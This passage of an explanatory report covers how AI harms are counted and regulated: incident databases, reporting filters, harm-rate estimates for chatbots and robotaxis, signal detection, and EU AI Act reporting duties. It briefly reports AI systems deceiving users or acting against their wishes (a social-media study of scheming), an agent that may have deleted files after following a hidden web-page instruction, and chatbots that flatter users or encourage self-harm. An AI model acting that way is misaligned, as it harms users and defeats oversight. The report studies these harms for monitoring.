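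AIM also replaced its older machine-learning techniques with language models in November 2024. The OECD is relabelling the earlier records, but until it finishes, a rise or fall in a chart that spans that date may be due to the new classifier rather than a real change in incidents.

### One error and six filters

Mengesha and colleagues describe six filters that a harm must pass before it appears in a public database. Green's case passed all six but could have failed at any of them.

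The first is detection. Somebody had to notice the false claim, and many patients never read their notes. The next is attribution, which means recognising that AI was involved. That was easier for Green because someone had asked her to consent to AI transcription, while a patient who hadn't been asked might have blamed the doctor.

The third filter is recording. The error in Green's case was in writing, whereas bad advice from a voice assistant may leave no trace. The fourth is disclosure, when the record reaches someone who will report it. Green spoke to a journalist, but many people would just ask the clinic to correct the mistake. Laws that require companies to report incidents could help here, although the reports may go to an authority and never reach the public.

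The fifth filter, capture, depended on a contributor finding the ABC article. For the last filter, scope, an editor had to judge that a false drug history was harmful and not merely inconvenient.

Losses at these filters multiply. If N harms occur and each filter passes a share p of those that reach it, then

records = N × p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄ × p₅ × p₆.

Even if each of the six filters passes 80% of the harms that reach it, only 26% get through all six (0.8 to the power of 6). The table below compares 100,000 harmful scribe errors with 100 injuries caused by driverless taxis. All the numbers are invented.

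| Filter | Scribe errors: share that passes | Errors left | Taxi injuries: share that passes | Injuries left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 20% | 20,000 | 100% | 100 |
| Attribution | 50% | 10,000 | 90% | 90 |
| Recording | 80% | 8,000 | 100% | 90 |
| Disclosure | 2% | 160 | 80% | 72 |
| Capture | 30% | 48 | 75% | 54 |
| Scope | 90% | 43 | 100% | 54 |

In this example, the database contains more records of taxi injuries than of scribe errors, although the errors are a thousand times as common. Publicity alone could also double the number of recorded scribe errors if it raised the disclosure rate from 2% to 4%.

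### Which harms get in

Mengesha and colleagues expect databases to over-record sudden, novel harms with an obvious link to AI, especially when the victim speaks English, has resources and complains publicly. The databases are likely to include a shocking chatbot reply that goes viral or a fatal crash that a regulator investigates. Discrimination revealed by a lawsuit has a moderate chance of being included, as do terrorism cases, which governments may keep secret for national security.

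Slow, diffuse and private harms are the least likely to be recorded. Mengesha and colleagues imagine a credit-scoring model in a non-English-speaking country that penalises people in certain postcodes. No applicant can afford to pursue the matter, and no journalist hears of it. The lender eventually replaces the model, and nobody ever identifies the pattern.

Atherton and McGregor expect their archive to under-represent harms inside private organisations and harms that look like ordinary administration. They also warn against reading a company's incident count as a measure of its safety, since the count may be high only because the company sells many products or because editors once tagged it too freely.

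### Rating severity with a language model

Counting incidents gives a false entry in a medical record the same weight as a death. The MIT AI Incident Tracker is meant to correct this by using a language model to rate the severity of each incident from reports in the AI Incident Database. MIT's *Harm Taxonomy* has 13 categories, including physical harm, financial loss and violations of human rights, each with five levels from negligible to catastrophic. Ten categories come from an existing taxonomy. MIT added psychological harm, child sexual exploitation and abuse, and epistemic harm, which roughly means damage to people's ability to know what is true.

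One incident can fall into several categories, so adding up the categories counts some incidents more than once. "Negligible" also includes incidents with no reported harm of that type. The scale, like the archive, misses harms that build up over many events, such as job losses.

MIT reports that the model agrees with a consensus of human experts about as well as two independent experts agree with each other. This is a lower standard than it may appear, because a consensus removes some of each expert's individual errors and is therefore easier to match than a single expert's judgment. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a pilot study that compared eight language models with two expert reviewers, partly to find ways to improve the tracker.

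The model still makes mistakes. According to the AI Incident Database's *Scalable AI Incident Classification*, the model writes a short justification for every decision, which helps researchers trace errors. But it uses only the information in the reports, so if a journalist got the number of injured people wrong, the model and both experts could agree on the wrong severity.

### Comparing the records with what companies disclose

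Companies with shares on US markets must tell investors about risks that a reasonable investor would consider important. Allmendinger and colleagues used the three databases to check whether those warnings covered the harms that later occurred. Of their 9,001 incidents, 1,901 involved a company that had filed reports with the US Securities and Exchange Commission both before and after the incident. They used language models to sort the incidents and the companies' warnings into the same 24 types of risk.

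In half of the cases (950), the company did not disclose the type of risk involved either before the incident or in its next report. In 845 cases it disclosed the risk both times, and in 99 only afterwards. Companies themselves reported fewer than 2% of the incidents.

Disclosure depended heavily on who bore the harm. The filings covered the relevant type of risk for 67% of system failures, such as errors and security flaws, but for only 2% of harms to society, such as disinformation and the concentration of power. For example, in November 2024 the Gemini chatbot of Alphabet, Google's parent company, told a student to die, and changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news sites by 60 to 80%. Alphabet's filings covered the type of risk involved in the chatbot incident but not the type involved in the loss of traffic.

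Companies that list many risks will match some incidents by chance. To test for this, Allmendinger and colleagues shuffled the risk types among each company's incidents from the same year. In the shuffled data, companies had disclosed the risk in advance for 29% of the harms to society, compared with 1% in the real data, so chance does not explain the gap.

The study does not show that companies broke the law, since a harm to the public may cost investors nothing. Its definition of disclosure is also generous, and almost half of the valid matches depended on a general sentence about the company's AI. The share of incidents with no matching disclosure fell from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026, but some of that improvement may come from standard warnings that reveal little about any product. Five large companies account for 76% of the matched incidents, so the result mostly describes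 them. OpenAI is missing because it had no such filings, although the databases link it to more incidents than any company in the study except Alphabet.

### Looking for legal compliance in news reports

Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz (2026), in *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance*, compared 480 incidents from the AI Incident Database with legal duties and voluntary standards for monitoring AI. They searched the reports for keywords and, in 77.1% of cases, found no evidence of the monitoring that the EU's AI Act requires. This is weak evidence that companies failed to monitor their systems, because a journalist writing about an injured patient, for example, has little reason to mention the manufacturer's monitoring plan. The incidents also go back to 2020, four years before the Act came into force.

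Mumtaz and colleagues also found that 87.5% of incidents that an organisation detected through its own monitoring showed full or partial compliance with the Act's monitoring rule, compared with 5.3% of those that outsiders detected. Much of this gap comes from the method, because they used how an incident was detected as part of their evidence of compliance. They point out that the first group had only 24 incidents, and that organisations with good monitoring may be better run in other ways.

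Outsiders such as journalists, users and researchers brought 456 of the 480 incidents to light, so these records depend heavily on people outside the company. Companies may detect more than 5% of failures, because a problem that a company finds and fixes quietly may never appear in the database.

### Collecting cases from social media

Researchers can also search for users' own accounts instead of relying on news reports. For *Scheming in the wild*, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) searched X for posts about AI systems that had deceived users or acted against their wishes. They argue that news-based databases favour emotional stories with measurable harm, and can take weeks or months to add a case.

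They looked for posts that mentioned AI, contained a word suggesting misbehaviour or alarm, and included either an image or a link to a chatbot conversation. They then narrowed the results in stages:

| Stage | Number remaining |
|---|---|
| Posts that matched the search | 3,391,950 |
| Posts left after a cheap language model removed those clearly off the subject | 183,420 |
| Posts that a stronger model scored at least 5 out of 9 for credible evidence | 895 |
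| Separate incidents after merging duplicates | 698 |

The researchers told the first model to keep anything doubtful, and the second to choose the lower score when unsure. They merged duplicates by grouping posts with similar wording, then looking for posts within 60 days of each other that described the same product doing the same thing. They also checked 14 viral cases individually.

Two people scored 52 posts before the stronger model was chosen, and their agreement was 0.70, where 1 is perfect. The best model's agreement with their consensus was 0.77, though the consensus was an easier target, as it was for MIT's model.

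This method doesn't have to wait for a reporter, but the other filters remain. A user still has to notice the behaviour, take a screenshot and post it. Many X users also work with AI or follow it closely. Screenshots are easy to fake. Shared links to a chatbot's own website are much harder to tamper with, but they can't show what an AI agent did on someone's computer. Shaffer Shane and colleagues instructed their model to reject jokes, promotions and implausible claims, but they accept that some false reports may have got through.

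### What news-based records can establish

News-based records have too many gaps and biases to show how common a harm is or which company is safest, but they can still support many useful conclusions that don't depend on knowing either.

In January 2026, according to the AI Incident Database, scammers used an AI-generated image of a missing puppy called Hazel to ask a couple in St. Petersburg, Florida, for a vet's fee. In April, a family in Deltona, Florida, reportedly had the same experience with a missing dog called Archer. If the reports are accurate, these two records establish that the fraud exists and that it works by pairing a convincing picture of a lost pet with an urgent bill. That is enough information for an animal shelter to warn owners and for a developer to add the trick to its tests, even if nobody knows how many other families received such messages.

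Public incident records usually describe what an AI system did without explaining why. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan explain in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) that finding out why an agent failed may require its activity logs, its instructions and details of the tools it used. Databases that depend on voluntary, public information rarely have these. For example, a database editor can learn from a news story that an agent deleted someone's files, but not whether it misunderstood the request or followed a hidden instruction on a web page.

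The number of genuine, separate cases on record also provides a lower bound on the true number. Mengesha and colleagues argue that so many harms go unreported that even a database with some duplicates probably gives a reasonable minimum. This is plausible for most harms, but AIM's 77 entries for three cases are a good reason to remove duplicates first. False allegations would also have to be removed.

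A minimum count may be far below the true total, as in the invented example, where 100,000 scribe errors left 43 records. Still, one confirmed case is enough to disprove a claim that a harm never happens. Mengesha and colleagues recommend surveys and data from the companies for harms that are very widespread, such as sexual deepfakes, or too private for most victims to report.

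## Turning incident counts into rates of harm

The number of incidents in a database is the product of three quantities:

recorded incidents = reporting propensity × exposure × harm rate

Reporting propensity is the share of harmful events that reach the database, so it combines the effects of all six filters that a scribe error or a taxi injury has to pass.

Suppose people have 10 million conversations a year with a chatbot about their medicines (the exposure). It gives dangerous advice in one conversation out of every 100,000 (the harm rate), and a database records a fifth of those cases, which makes 20 records. The next year there are 40. Here are four ways that could happen:

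| What changed | Reporting propensity | Conversations | Harm rate per 100,000 | Harmful conversations | Records |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (First year) | 20% | 10 million | 1 | 100 | 20 |
| More reporting | 40% | 10 million | 1 | 100 | 40 |
| More use | 20% | 20 million | 1 | 200 | 40 |
| Worse advice | 20% | 10 million | 2 | 200 | 40 |
| Much more use, better advice | 20% | 40 million | 0.5 | 200 | 40 |

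A regulator who sees only the last column can't tell these cases apart. If only reporting has improved, harm has not increased. In the bottom row, the chatbot is half as dangerous as before but harms twice as many people.

Mengesha and colleagues try to separate these causes by estimating harm and exposure for two periods and comparing how fast each has grown. They trust the direction of change more than the absolute numbers, because a constant bias cancels out in a comparison. If a source catches 5% of cases in both years, its count grows as fast as the true number, but if its share rises to 10% in the second year, the comparison is wrong by a factor of two.

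### Questions, evidence and trends

The method starts with a "monitoring question" in four parts: who or what is at risk (the subject), what exposes them to the harm (the opportunity), which harmful event to count (the risk event), and over what period (the timeframe). The question "Are chatbots driving people to suicide?" specifies none of the four. It could refer to deaths, users or conversations, among teenagers or everybody, and each version could have a different answer.

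The analyst then estimates harm and exposure in each period, using the best evidence available:

| Tier | Method | Example or condition |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Read the number from an authoritative source | Crash reports that companies must file |
| 2 | Combine several partial sources | Census data plus a survey of scam calls, to estimate how many people voice-cloning fraud reaches |
| 3 | Ask experts for a plausible range | No public figures support even a rough estimate |
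| 4 | Abstain | The experts disagree, or their range spans more than a factor of 100 |

The result is only as reliable as the weaker of the two estimates. Mengesha and colleagues treat abstaining as a finding because it shows which data a government lacks.

Finally, the two trends place the question in a grid:

| | Harm rate falling | Harm rate rising |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure rising | Mitigating: keep monitoring closely | Escalating: respond urgently |
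| Exposure falling | Receding: continue the current approach | Concentrating: protect the people still exposed |

The labels describe the direction of a trend but not the size of the problem, so a small problem can be labelled "escalating" while a much larger one is labelled "mitigating". Total harm grows even under a "mitigating" label if exposure rises faster than the harm rate falls.

### Chatbots and self-harm

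Mengesha and colleagues' main example concerns conversations in which people in the United States seek support from a chatbot about suicidal thoughts or self-harm. They ask how often the chatbot encourages such thoughts or fails to discourage them, and compare 2024 with 2025. They found no source that had counted these conversations, so they built a tier 2 estimate:

1. Users. ChatGPT had about 140 million weekly users in January 2024, 300 million a year later and 850 million in December 2025. About 18% were in the United States. Adjusting for ChatGPT's share of traffic to the main chatbots gives about 34 million weekly US users of all chatbots at the start and 243 million at the end.
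2. Exposure. Mengesha and colleagues took OpenAI's 0.15% estimate for suicidal planning or intent and applied it to every chatbot and every month.
3. Harm. OpenAI had also published results from a set of difficult conversations about self-harm. From these, Mengesha and colleagues estimated that 60% of replies were undesirable until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October. They multiplied each month's exposure by the matching share.

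| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure: conversations seeking support | 4 million | 12 million | Tripled |
| Harm: conversations with a harmful response | 2.4 million | 4 million | Up by two-thirds |
| Harm rate | 0.60 | 0.33 | Down by 44% |

The result is "mitigating" because exposure rose and the harm rate fell, even though there were 1.6 million more harmful responses in the second year than in the first. The counts include conversations in which a reply merely failed to discourage someone, so they don't measure injuries.

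A classifier then estimates how firmly the evidence supports that label. It measures the trend in the harm rate on a logarithmic scale as ln(4/2.4) − ln(12/4) ≈ −0.59, where a negative number means a fall. The analyst also gives each estimate an uncertainty factor, here two for harm and 1.5 for exposure. A factor of two means the true value has a 95% chance of lying between half and double the estimate.

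The software draws many random values from those ranges and classifies each combination. With these inputs, the harm rate falls in about 82% of the draws, rises in about 14% and hardly changes in the rest. Because the draws disagree, the software then moves more of the weight to "unclassifiable". The published weights are 58.6% mitigating, 31.6% unclassifiable and 9.8% escalating.

The uncertainty factors are rough judgments, and the result is sensitive to them. Raising the factor for harm from two to three would cut the weight on "mitigating" to about 40% and make "unclassifiable" the leading answer.

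### Testing the self-harm estimate

Mengesha and colleagues calculated the harm figure by multiplying exposure by the share of bad replies, so dividing harm by exposure returns that share, not a rate based on observed harm. The 0.60 for 2024 is the 60% they started with, and the 0.33 for 2025 is an average of 60%, 20% and 8%, weighted by the number of users each month.

The harm rate would therefore still fall even if the 0.15% figure and the number of US users were both badly wrong. But the fall depends almost entirely on one company's tests of its own models, in conversations chosen because they were difficult. If ordinary conversations go wrong a tenth as often, the totals shrink to 240,000 and 400,000. OpenAI separately estimates that an update cut unsatisfactory replies by 65% in ordinary use, which supports the trend but is not independent evidence.

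The strongest assumption is that every other chatbot behaved like ChatGPT. If ChatGPT had two-thirds of the users in 2025 and the other chatbots did not improve, the overall harm rate would be 0.42, still well below 0.60. If the others were initially much safer than ChatGPT, giving bad replies only 20% of the time, that rate would have had to rise above 80% to cancel out ChatGPT's improvement. So even if this assumption is wrong, the overall trend probably still holds.

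The national average could easily hide a group for whom things got worse. Character.AI had 28 million monthly users in 2024 and 45 million in 2025, far fewer than ChatGPT, so the average would barely change if Character.AI's replies got worse. The platform is popular with teenagers, who were involved in most of the well-known deaths, and characters on such platforms tend to agree with users rather than challenge them. Mengesha and colleagues suggest analyzing teenagers and character platforms separately.

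Comparing whole years also hides changes within them. On the same assumptions, there were about 31,000 harmful conversations a week in January 2024 (34 million × 0.15% × 60%) and about 29,000 in December 2025 (243 million × 0.15% × 8%). If the number of users grew steadily in between, the weekly figure peaked at roughly 150,000 in July 2025, just before OpenAI released a new model. Total harm was higher in 2025 than in 2024, but by the end of 2025 the weekly figure had returned to about its January 2024 level. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that their classifier misses such reversals.

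Matching entries in the AI Incident Database rose from two in 2024 to 12 in 2025, but only six of the 12 were about individual people. Three described safety tests, and three were general stories, including one about OpenAI's estimate of how many users show signs of suicidal thinking. Individual cases therefore tripled from two to six, in line with the threefold rise in exposure. Counting all 12 entries would have made the harm rate appear to double. These numbers are too small to support a trend either way, and the software that searches the database reports no trend when either year has fewer than three matches.

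### Why deliberate harms are harder

Mengesha and colleagues could not classify AI-enabled cyberattacks on large financial companies. Their best source was Verizon's yearly survey of security breaches. Confirmed breaches at large financial organisations fell from 117 to 50 between the two years, while breaches across the whole financial sector rose from 927 to 1,300. The organisation's size was unknown in most cases, so the apparent fall could easily be noise. The survey also did not record whether attackers had used AI, so Mengesha and colleagues had to assume that practically all sophisticated attackers did.

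Exposure was a bigger obstacle, because nobody knows how many attacks these companies faced, including the ones that failed. Of the incidents that large financial organisations contributed to the survey, 87% in the first year and 96% in the second were successful breaches. Attackers are unlikely to succeed that often. More probably, companies deal with failed attacks internally and outsiders never hear of them.

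Investment scams that use deepfakes had the same problem. The FBI received about 48,000 complaints of investment fraud in 2024 and 73,000 in 2025, but it did not count those that mentioned AI until 2025, so there is no earlier figure to compare. Older surveys suggest that only about 4.8% of victims of mass-market fraud complain to a government body or a consumer organisation, which would make the true number of victims about 20 times the number who complain. To measure exposure, an analyst would need to know how many fake pitches Americans saw. The number of American adults online, about 249 million, is easy to find, but it hardly changes from year to year, while the number of scams each of them encounters may change a lot.

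Mengesha and colleagues suspect that exposure to these scams is growing faster than the losses, which would mean people are getting better at spotting them. They leave the question unclassified because this is only a guess. Exposure to scams is harder to measure than chatbot use, because a chatbot company knows how many conversations it hosts, while fraudsters have no reason to publish how many people hung up.

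### Self-driving cars

Self-driving cars are the best-measured case, because the law requires companies to report crashes and miles driven are an obvious measure of exposure. Since 2021, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has collected crash reports from companies named in its Standing General Order. The order covers automated driving systems, which do all the driving, and "Level 2" systems, which assist a human driver.

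NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) sets out the current crash-reporting rules. A company must report a crash if the system was on at any point in the 30 seconds beforehand and the crash was serious enough. The report is due within five days if someone died or went to hospital, an airbag inflated, or the vehicle hit a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user. For automated driving systems, the same deadline applies if a vehicle needed towing. Companies must also report these systems' less serious crashes monthly if they caused property damage, although many minor crashes in which another driver hits the car no longer count.

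A company that learns of an alleged crash, even from a lawsuit or a newspaper, must report it without waiting to confirm the facts. Together with the cars' own sensors, this rule should make the reporting propensity for serious crashes very high, though not perfect. Consumer Reports (2025), a US consumer organisation, complained that the latest changes to the order did little about underreporting by companies. NHTSA also says some companies confused the two types of system in earlier reports.

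The order does not collect mileage, although investigators can ask for it later. NHTSA describes the order as an early warning of possible defects and says it is not designed for "apples-to-apples" comparisons. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) similarly argues that crash counts without a measure of exposure do not separate how a system drives from how much it drives. Researchers therefore often get the miles from the companies. For example, *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), a paper on insurance pricing, uses the mileage totals that the robotaxi company Waymo publishes about itself.

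Mengesha and colleagues counted 537 reported crashes of automated vehicles in 2024 and 1,021 in 2025. They estimated that the vehicles drove about 57 million miles in 2024 and 187 million in 2025, so the crash rate fell from 9.4 to 5.4 per million miles. Their classifier gave "mitigating" a weight of 91%, much higher than for chatbots, mainly because they considered the crash count accurate to within about 10%.

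That seems too trusting, because NHTSA amended the order in April 2025 and stopped requiring reports of many minor crashes. Some of the fall must come from the new rule, but probably not all of it. At the 2024 rate, the cars would have had about 1,760 reportable crashes in 2025. To explain the whole fall, the amendment would have had to exempt about 740 of them from reporting, or two in five, even though it came partway through the year.

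### Comparing robotaxis with human drivers

A falling crash rate doesn't show whether robotaxis are safer than the drivers they replace. Waymo publishes its own comparison, which by June 2026 covered 271.3 million miles without a human driver in five US metropolitan areas.

| Outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |
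| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
| Airbag inflated in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |

The human figures come from police reports and estimates of miles driven, and Waymo has to adjust them. It leaves out freeways, where its own cars have driven relatively little. It gives more weight to the districts its cars visit most, because crash rates vary by location. The benchmark for injury crashes is 6.71 per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix. Waymo also counts crashed vehicles rather than crashes, because a collision between two human drivers is one crash but involves two vehicles. Counting crashes would make human drivers look nearly twice as safe as they are.

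The most debatable adjustment is for crashes that drivers never report to the police. Waymo raises the human figure for injury crashes on the assumption that 32% go unreported, a national estimate that may not fit each city. Without this adjustment, Waymo would still have about 74% fewer injury crashes.

Chance is also unlikely to explain the figure for serious injuries, even though it rests on only about three Waymo crashes. Human drivers would have had about 58 over the same distance. With three observed crashes, the 95% confidence interval for the expected number runs from about 0.6 to 8.8, and even 8.8 would be 85% fewer than the human benchmark.

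Two other objections are stronger. Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) object that the cars drive only on urban roads the company has already mapped, so the results may not carry over to other places. The human benchmark also includes drunk drivers and old cars, which makes it the right comparison for the effect on today's roads but an easy one for a machine to beat. A study of insurance claims over 25.3 million Waymo miles partly addresses this benchmark problem. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing* summarises the study as finding 92% fewer injury claims for Waymo than for drivers overall, and 90% fewer than for drivers of recent cars with modern safety features. Waymo worked on the study with Swiss Re, a reinsurance company.

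Robotaxis also sometimes travel empty, so there are fewer people inside who could be hurt. Waymo replies that airbags inflate whether or not anyone is on board, and crashes that set off airbags fell by about as much as injury crashes. The company says it has not driven far enough for a statistically reliable comparison of deaths alone.

Waymo has a stake in the results, but outsiders can check much of its work. It publishes its mileage and identifies which crashes in NHTSA's public records it counted. Researchers can also make their own comparisons from federal data, as *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) does with the crash reports and a national sample of police records. Nothing similar exists for chatbots, whose conversations only the companies can count.

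### Incidents and usage across frontier AI

Insurers would like a similar rate for frontier AI, the most advanced general-purpose models, because they need to measure a risk to price it sensibly. In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) looked for an equivalent of deaths per mile driven. The lead author works for an AI insurance company, and the other contributors include insurers, academics and staff of AI developers.

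They had no single measure of incidents or usage, so they built an index of each, set to one in 2023. The incident index averages four series: entries in the AI Incident Database, lawsuits, and disclosures from OpenAI and from Anthropic, such as banned accounts and reports of child abuse material. The usage index combines user numbers for ChatGPT and Gemini, messages sent to ChatGPT, the amount of text that models process, and companies' spending on access to models. Spending counts twice to balance the consumer figures.

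By 2025, the incident index had reached 3.77 and the usage index 19.26, so incidents per unit of usage had fallen by about 80%. Trout and colleagues tested this result by recalculating the ratio without each data series and without each pair of series. The ratio fell in 44 of the 45 versions. In the exception, the incident index contained only the companies' own disclosures, and Trout and colleagues attribute much of that result to missing data from 2023.

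This test shows that no single series produces the decline, but it can't detect a bias common to several series. The obvious candidate is a fall in the share of harms that get reported. Lawsuits take time and money, and a small group of volunteers finds most entries in the AI Incident Database. Neither the number of lawsuits nor the volunteers' output can easily grow nineteenfold in two years, so the ratio could fall even if AI remained as harmful per use. Trout and colleagues suspect that underreporting in the database is growing, and that it heavily outweighs the extra reports that media attention brings.

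The companies' figures are biased in a different way because they count bans, which often prevent harm rather than record it and which also rise when detection improves. Trout and colleagues argue that this inflates the incident index, so the real improvement is larger than it appears. They may be right about those series, but nobody knows which bias is larger. They call the incident index "a very noisy signal" and describe their conclusion as directional because it rests on three yearly data points.

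Their closest like-for-like comparison shows a much smaller improvement. Between 2024 and 2025, OpenAI's moderation actions and reports grew 5.1 times while daily messages to ChatGPT grew 5.8 times, so actions and reports per message fell by only about 12%. This comparison covers one year rather than two, but it suggests that much of the 80% improvement may come from dividing one kind of activity by another.

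Even a reliable fall in this ratio would not be enough for an insurer to conclude that the rate of harm had fallen, because the index gives a wrongful death lawsuit the same weight as a copyright claim. Trout and colleagues believe that the worst incidents are becoming more severe.

### Finding signals without knowing exposure

Drug regulators have dealt with missing exposure data for decades. They receive voluntary reports of side effects, often without knowing how many people took the drug or how many side effects went unreported. They use a standard measure called the proportional reporting ratio to check whether a particular problem makes up an unusually large share of the reports about one drug.

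Here is an invented example:

| | Liver injury | Other problems | All reports | Share with liver injury |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New drug | 25 | 475 | 500 | 5% |
| All other drugs | 1,000 | 99,000 | 100,000 | 1% |

If a and b are the two counts for the new drug, and c and d are the counts for the others, then

ratio = [a / (a + b)] / [c / (c + d)] = 5% / 1% = 5.

Liver injury makes up five times as large a share of reports about the new drug. If twice as many people had taken it, there would be about 50 reports of liver injury and 950 of other problems, and the share would still be 5%. The share would also stay the same if doctors reported everything about a new drug twice as readily. In the identity at the start of this section, exposure and reporting propensity multiply both the top and the bottom of the fraction, so they cancel.

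By a common rule of thumb, a result counts as a signal if there are at least three reports, the ratio is at least two and a statistical test suggests the result is unlikely to be due to chance. A signal is a reason to investigate, not an estimate of risk. For example, a drug that doubled the risk of every side effect would have a ratio of one for all of them.

The ratio is also misleading if reporting changes for one problem only. A television programme about liver injury could create a signal by itself. Extra reports of another problem can also hide a signal. If the new drug also produced 1,500 reports of a harmless rash, liver injury would fall to 25 of 2,000 reports, or 1.25%, and the signal would disappear although the danger to the liver had not changed.

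Officials who run VAERS, the US vaccine reporting system, use similar reasoning. As Dai and colleagues explain, they look for side effects that are reported more often than expected from a baseline and then investigate, rather than treating a single report as proof of a problem. Breaking the reports down by group can also show who is most at risk. Doctors first noticed heart inflammation after COVID-19 vaccination in individual patients, and later analysis, including of VAERS reports, showed that the extra risk was concentrated in younger men.

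### Aggregated individual reporting for AI

Dai and colleagues want something similar for AI, which they call aggregated individual reporting. People who use or are affected by a particular system report problems to an organisation that runs the scheme. The organisation combines the reports over time to find patterns, and decides in advance what kind of pattern would make it act. Dai and colleagues know of no public scheme for AI in mainstream use that does all of this. News-based databases cover too many systems, and programmes that pay people to find bugs usually fix each bug without looking for a pattern.

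The proportional reporting ratio could fit into such a scheme. Suppose that in 240 of the 6,000 reports about a new version of a chatbot, people say it encouraged someone to stop taking medication, compared with 100 of the 20,000 reports about earlier versions. The shares are 4% and 0.5%, so the ratio is eight. An outside group could calculate this without knowing how many people use the chatbot. A formal scheme might also catch problems that are too dull or too rare to go viral, unlike those with OpenAI's April 2025 update.

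Applying the method to AI would require every report to identify the system's version, which users often don't know. It would also require a consistent list of problems, like the one medicine has for side effects. The choice of comparison also matters, because comparing one chatbot with the rest won't reveal flattery if they all flatter users equally.

Some people are also more likely to report than others. Dai and colleagues discuss a method for detecting whether a bank's loan algorithm harms a particular group. To account for uneven reporting, the method assumes a limit on how much reporting rates can differ between groups. If the true difference is larger, it could miss a group that is being harmed or raise a false alarm about another.

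Collecting complaints achieves little if nobody looks at them together. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau passes each complaint to the bank concerned, which must answer the customer. Dai and colleagues found no case in which patterns in the bureau's complaint database had led to enforcement or new laws, even though academics had found worrying trends in it.

Who runs the scheme also affects what it can achieve. A developer knows when it changed its model and can reverse the change, but it can also ignore the results. A hospital that buys an AI scribe can collect its doctors' corrections, warn them about common errors and press the supplier for a fix. An outside group has only the reports and whatever pressure it can apply. In 2020 and 2021, Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, gathered reports from volunteers about YouTube videos they regretted watching. It found that YouTube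 had recommended a disproportionate share of these videos, and that people in non-English-speaking countries were worst affected. YouTube responded publicly but never disclosed whether it had changed its algorithm.

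## Legal duties to monitor and report

A law can require a company to tell an authority what went wrong. Volunteers can report only what they notice, and YouTube did not have to tell Mozilla what it had done about the volunteers' reports. In July 2025, only China and the EU had such reporting laws for general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). California and New York have since passed their own, and in October 2026 the US federal government began designing a reporting process.

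### High-risk systems in the EU

Most duties in the EU's AI Act concern systems it classifies as high-risk. The European Commission's overview, *AI Act*, gives examples such as software that scores exams, sorts CVs, decides on loans or identifies people at a distance.

Suppose the company behind the homework chatbot also sells software that marks school-leaving exams. A chatbot that only explains homework is probably not high-risk, but the marking software is. Article 72 requires the company to collect and analyse data on how the software performs for as long as schools use it. The company must also follow a written monitoring plan, which is part of the software's technical documentation.

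Article 73 requires it to report any "serious incident", meaning an incident or malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to:

- a death, or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU legal obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

If the software marked down pupils from one ethnic group, the company would probably have to report a breach of fundamental rights to the market surveillance authority, the national body that polices products on sale. The deadline is two days for disruption of infrastructure, ten days for a death and 15 days for other serious incidents, according to *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026). The company can send an incomplete report first to meet the deadline, but it has to investigate (Taylor Wessing,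 2025).

The definition leaves out near misses. If a teacher noticed the biased marks before the results went out, the company would not have to report anything under Article 73.

### Which EU duties apply now

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), also called the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed many of the rules for high-risk systems. According to its text, the European Parliament approved it on 16 June and the Council on 29 June, and their presidents signed it on 8 July. It appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July and entered into force three days later. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, gives the adoption date as 29 May. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* gives the same June dates as the regulation, so 29 May is almost certainly a mistake.

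The regulation moved the start of the rules on classifying high-risk systems, and of most duties attached to them:

- from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for listed uses, such as exam marking, recruitment and policing
- from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have EU safety rules, such as medical devices

Articles 72 and 73 are in a different chapter, which the regulation did not postpone, so they have formally applied since 2 August 2026. But they cover only high-risk systems, and the rules that make a system high-risk don't apply yet. Therefore, probably nobody has to file an Article 73 report before December 2027, although no court has ruled on this.

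Many products could stay outside the rules for much longer. If the marking software goes on sale before the rules apply to it, the Act will cover it only if its design later changes significantly. New copies of the same version are exempt too. A company could sell unchanged software for years without having to report a serious incident. Systems intended for public authorities, such as a state exam board, must comply by 2 August 2030 at the latest.

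The official guidance is also late. The European Commission opened a consultation on its draft guidance for Article 73 in September 2025 (*Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents*, 2025). The law firm Latham & Watkins expected the final version to apply from August 2026, but the Commission had not published it when the Future of Privacy Forum reviewed the timetable in summer 2026. The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance on monitoring plans under Article 72, three months before the first high-risk rules apply.

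Several countries also had no one to receive the reports because they had yet to appoint the authorities that would supervise certain systems, according to the Future of Privacy Forum.

### The most capable general-purpose models

One EU reporting duty applies now to providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The AI Act presumes that a model poses this risk if it was trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Article 55, as quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, requires these providers to "keep track of, document and report, without undue delay" serious incidents and possible fixes. Reports go to the AI Office, part of the European Commission.

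This duty began on 2 August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce it a year later. Companies have until August 2027 to make models released before the duty began comply. The Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, according to a training company's article, *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* (Hennis, 2026).

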